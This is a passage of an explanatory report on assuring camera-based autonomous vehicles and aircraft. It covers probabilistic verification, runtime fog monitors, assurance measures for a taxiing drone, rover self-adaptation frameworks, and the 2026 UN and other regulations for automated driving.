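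Moving the system to another town raises the same doubt, which Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) quantify in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*. They model a camera-guided system as a set of situations with probabilities of moving between them, and use test data to give each probability a range instead of a single value. A verification program then computes the highest failure probability possible within those ranges. Before relying on the result in a new place, they collect runs there and calculate the probability that the new values lie within the old ranges.

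Suppose the range for detecting a pedestrian in one frame is 90% to 96%. If the detector finds 465 of 500 pedestrians in the new town, the probability that the true rate there is within the range is about 99%, assuming all rates were equally likely beforehand. If it finds 450, the probability is slightly under half. The final guarantee therefore has two numbers, the probability that the model applies in the new place and a measure of how safe the system is if it does. Peper and colleagues tried the method on a synthetic waypoint-following task and a simulated car that has to climb a hill, both far simpler than driving on a street.

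Small errors in the simulator can matter a great deal when failures are rare. If the real average detection range in mist is 39 m instead of the simulated 40 m, the real collision rate is 2.2 times the simulated one, which exceeds the argument's factor of two. About 90 track measurements averaging 40 m would be enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the real average is long enough to keep the collision rate within that factor. These measurements don't require near misses, because the car can brake early once it has detected the dummy. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page on a site that tracks vehicle regulations, a June 2026 proposal would add a requirement to the United Nations rules on automated driving that manufacturers document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools.

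The success criterion can be faulty even when the simulation is accurate. If the test software records a collision only when the front bumper touches someone, it counts a run as a success when a pedestrian walks into the side of the moving car. Engineers can check the software by giving it recordings of known failures. If it detects all 60 failures in a varied set, its miss rate is at most about 5%, and the 0.05% bound on collisions rises only to 0.053%.

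Such errors are easy to make. In Langford's dissertation, a rule for a rover's tyre friction sets the desired reading at 2 and the lowest acceptable reading at 1.5. The printed code compares the reading with 0.5, the width of the acceptable range, so it would rate a reading of 1 as fully satisfactory. The rover's own software was apparently correct, since it gave a reading of 1.9 a score of about 0.8 out of 1.

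The last doubt is whether the evidence still applies after the software changes, which is why the claim names version 3.2. At the pace of the commercial truck simulations, 6,000 runs take 78 hours, so the developer can repeat them for every version. If an update changes the perception network, the track crew also has to measure detection ranges again, but it can reuse the braking measurements if the brakes and their controller are the same. Ellis and colleagues note that tools for automatically tracing results throughout a system's life can reduce the work of collecting this evidence.

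### Enforcing a limit while the car drives

The claim covers light mist, but fog can arrive while the car is on the road. A runtime monitor checks, during operation, whether the system is still within its limits and triggers a response if it isn't. For the invented car, a monitor could estimate visibility and reduce the speed from 14 to 11 m/s in fog.

The monitor doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose that 10% of encounters happen in fog and the rest in light mist:

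| Share of fog encounters that the monitor recognises | Overall collision rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.23% |
| 60% | 0.099% |
| 95% | 0.020% |
| 100% | 0.009% |

By this calculation, the car just meets a limit of 0.1% if the monitor recognises 60% of the fog. This assumes that the fog the monitor misses is no more dangerous than the fog it recognises. That assumption may well be wrong if the monitor and the pedestrian detector use the same camera, because a dirty lens could impair both. If the car hits the pedestrian in 20% of the encounters that the monitor misses, the overall rate is 0.11% even when the monitor recognises 95% of the fog. The tester therefore has to run the car and the monitor together and count the collisions that occur while the monitor reports no problem.

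False alarms also cause problems. At 11 m/s the car takes 27% longer to cover the same distance, and an operator may switch off a monitor that slows the car too often. A stronger response can create a new hazard. For instance, the car might brake to a stop in fast traffic because the monitor misclassifies a bright sky as fog.

### Assurance measures for a taxiing aircraft

A monitor can also report a probability instead of a verdict. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) defines an assurance measure as the probability that a system has a stated property. The paper's example is an unmanned aircraft that taxies by camera. Like TaxiNet, it uses a network to estimate heading error and distance from the centreline, and a conventional controller to steer. The property is that the nose wheel stays within 2 m of the centreline.

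The aircraft's true position is unknown during taxiing, so Asaadi and colleagues calculate its probabilities with a dynamic Bayesian network. This is a model of several variables, linked by conditional probabilities, that repeats at every time step. It divides the possible distances to the left and right of the centreline into nine intervals, seven of them within the 2 m limit. At each step:

1. A set of 280 decision trees converts the camera image into a probability for each interval.
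2. A separate check reports whether the image is unlike the training data, in which case the image counts for less.
3. The model takes into account the previous position and the previous estimates of distance and heading, because those estimates determined the steering.
4. The probabilities of the seven inner intervals add up to the assurance measure.

The model also predicts the aircraft's position up to two seconds ahead. Asaadi and colleagues based this period on how long the aircraft takes to leave the runway after crossing the 2 m limit. If the probability of being outside the limit reaches 30%, they treat the claim as no longer true, and the software can then slow or stop the aircraft. Their industry partners helped choose the 30% threshold to balance the risk of leaving the runway against the risk of stopping too often.

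They tested the model in a flight simulator and compared it with simply trusting the network's own distance estimate. Three of the results were:

| Network's training images | Test conditions | Violations found from the network's estimate | Violations found by the model | False alarms from the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Clear, 10:15 a.m. | 87% | 100% | 0% |
| Clear weather | Overcast, 12:15 p.m. | 1% | 99% | 20% |
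| Clear weather | Clear, 11:45 a.m. | 20% | 80% | 2% |

In the overcast test, the network's estimate was almost useless for detecting when the aircraft had strayed, but the model found nearly every violation. The model also raised a false alarm in a fifth of the cases where the aircraft was within the limit. At 11:45 a.m., it missed one violation in five. Its training data came from the same flight simulator, so these figures don't show how it would perform at a real airport.

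Taken literally, the 30% threshold would also let the aircraft keep taxiing when the model has no usable information about its position. The researchers designed the model to spread its probability evenly over the nine intervals when the inputs don't resemble its data. Two of the intervals lie outside the limit, so an even spread gives a violation a probability of 2/9, or 22%, which is below the threshold. A separate rule that slows the aircraft whenever the inputs are unfamiliar would close this gap.

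In earlier work on the same aircraft, Asaadi, Denney and Pai (*Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components*, 2019) measured only the error of the network's distance estimate. They used this measurement in an argument that accurate estimates help keep the aircraft near the centreline, which makes it less likely to leave the runway. As with any learned component, the link between the network's accuracy and the aircraft's behaviour needs its own evidence.

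### Predicting when a detector will fail

MoDALAS, a framework in Langford's dissertation, predicts how well a learned component will perform and uses that prediction to decide how the whole machine should behave. Langford demonstrates it on a laboratory rover that has to avoid people and vehicles. The rover detects them with one neural network. A second network, the behaviour oracle, receives the same camera images and predicts how well the first will perform.

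To train the oracle, a tool adds simulated rain, dust or lens flare of varying strength to images and measures the detector's recall (the share of objects it finds) with and without the disturbance. The predicted loss of recall determines the response:

| Predicted loss of recall | Rover's response |
|---|---|
| Under 5% | Normal driving |
| 5% to 10% | Speed of at most 0.2 m/s and at least 1 m from objects |
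| 10% or more | Halt |

These rules are part of a goal model, a tree that breaks the rover's purpose down into requirements that software can check. The same tree covers conventional parts, such as positioning and tyre pressure. When a dust cloud appears and the oracle predicts a 7% loss, the software detects that the rover is moving too fast and is too close to objects. It then selects a stored response and changes the path planner's settings. It restores the original settings when the dust clears.

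Strict limits can trigger needless interventions, so engineers can allow less critical requirements to be only partly met. In one example, a rover's friction reading scores 0.80 and its tyre pressure 0.95. The software compares the lower score with a threshold of 0.5 and lets the rover continue. Under strict limits, both readings would have failed.

AC-ROS, another tool in the dissertation, makes the assurance case part of the rover's software. Each piece of evidence at the bottom of the tree is a function that the software evaluates using current sensor data. If the case no longer holds, the software looks for an adaptation that restores it, such as switching from cameras to a laser scanner.

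The demonstration of MoDALAS covers a few scenarios and doesn't compare collision rates with and without the framework, so it shows how the method works but not how much safer it makes the rover. The oracle was trained on rain, dust and lens flare, and its predictions for snow or a cracked lens could be wrong. It also predicts average recall, and a detector whose recall drops by only 3% on average may still miss the one pedestrian in front of the rover.

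### Should confidence in an assurance case be a number?

Asaadi and colleagues want confidence expressed as a number because software can act on a probability during a mission, but not on a written argument. Numbers also reveal disagreements, since two assessors may both be "highly confident" while one means 90% and the other 99.9%. They criticize earlier methods that calculate confidence from the structure of the argument, because those methods depend on subjective inputs, which makes their results hard to validate objectively and repeatably.

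Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, safety researchers at NASA, argued in 2017 that the methods for such calculations need more validation before anyone relies on them to approve a critical system. They reviewed the published methods and found that proponents usually supported them with an example that gave a plausible result, rather than a controlled experiment or a historical study. They also showed that the methods can give implausible results.

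The braking claim shows how such a calculation can go wrong. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident in the answer to each of the five doubts. If the answers are independent, the chance that all five are right is 0.95⁵ = 77%. If nothing is known about how they depend on each other, the chance could be anywhere from 75% to 95%. An engineer who splits each doubt into two and assigns 95% to every part gets 60% from the same evidence, again assuming independence. Averaging is worse, because nine items at 100% and the brakes at 0% still average 90%.

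Much of the dispute is about whether anyone can check the number against events. For the aircraft, a tester could take every moment when the model gave a 95% probability of being within the limit and count how often the aircraft was within it. Asaadi and colleagues instead report how often the model's yes-or-no outputs were correct. There is no comparable set of cases for checking a claim of 95% confidence that no important condition is missing. A developer can therefore defend a number for the simulated collision rate or the monitor's misses more easily than one for the completeness of the list of conditions. It is better to state openly that the list's completeness is an assumption.

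### What standards ask for

UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, calls for a safety case, which is an assurance case about safety. It lists topics the case must address but lets the developer choose the tests and acceptable values. It also calls for the developer to track indicators, while the system is in service, that would show a claim has become false. For the braking claim, one indicator could be how often the car detects a pedestrian at less than 21 m.

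ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, such as when a camera system works as designed but can't recognise a pedestrian in fog. The developer has to evaluate known hazardous scenarios and show that the remaining risk from unknown ones is acceptably low. Searches mainly help to find unknown scenarios, while random tests and road driving help to estimate the remaining risk.

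The University of York developed two methods for building the argument. AMLAS covers a learned component, from its safety requirements and data to its training, verification and deployment. It requires verification data that the component's developers haven't used. SACE covers the whole autonomous system in its surroundings, including what the system does when it leaves its intended operating conditions. The fog monitor belongs to that part of the argument.

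In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks applicants to define the operational design domain of each learned component and to show that the component performs well on data it was not trained on. The US Federal Aviation Administration, in its 2024 roadmap, distinguishes systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that keep learning in use. Evidence for a fixed version would not automatically apply to a system that keeps learning.

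A 2023 US Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons requires realistic testing, and further testing after changes. Such requirements are hard to put into practice. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) found that the Department of the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing and sustaining AI. The Air Force's traditional sequence of technical tests followed by operational ones doesn't suit software that engineers keep retraining. The report calls for equipment that records what the system encounters in service, so that testers can evaluate each new model under both old and newly observed conditions.

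### The rules on automated driving in 2026

In June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations approved the first global rules for automated driving systems. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers need an audited safety management system, credible test environments, evidence that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, and continuous monitoring in service. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the January draft, emphasises that the draft relies on a safety case instead of a single performance figure.

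The rules are Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the Canadian law firm Bennett Jones, explains that a system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver and can't rely on software that modifies itself by learning in real time. Excluding such software makes the doubt about software versions easier to handle, but ordinary updates still raise it.

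Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) still called it a draft in a notice dated 30 July, although UN News had expected the rules to take effect about a month after the vote. The regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months, so it can't take effect before the end of January 2027. Countries also have to put the global regulation into their own law, as Bennett Jones points out for Canada. Guidance on what evidence will satisfy the rules was also still a draft before a September session, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomes the rules as a beginning and warns against treating them as definitive validation of the technology.

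The European Union's approval rules for fully automated vehicles are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), whose latest consolidated text dates from 24 March 2026. The original version gives one death per 10 million hours of operation as an example of acceptable risk. Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence from driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death, or about 3,400 years for one car driving day and night.

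Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. In 2025 the government said it planned to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the federal road-safety regulator can require a recall if it finds a defect. The regulator has prepared a paper for a UN meeting in October 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the paper's potential chapters include a safety case, along with work zones, remote assistance and behaviour after a crash.
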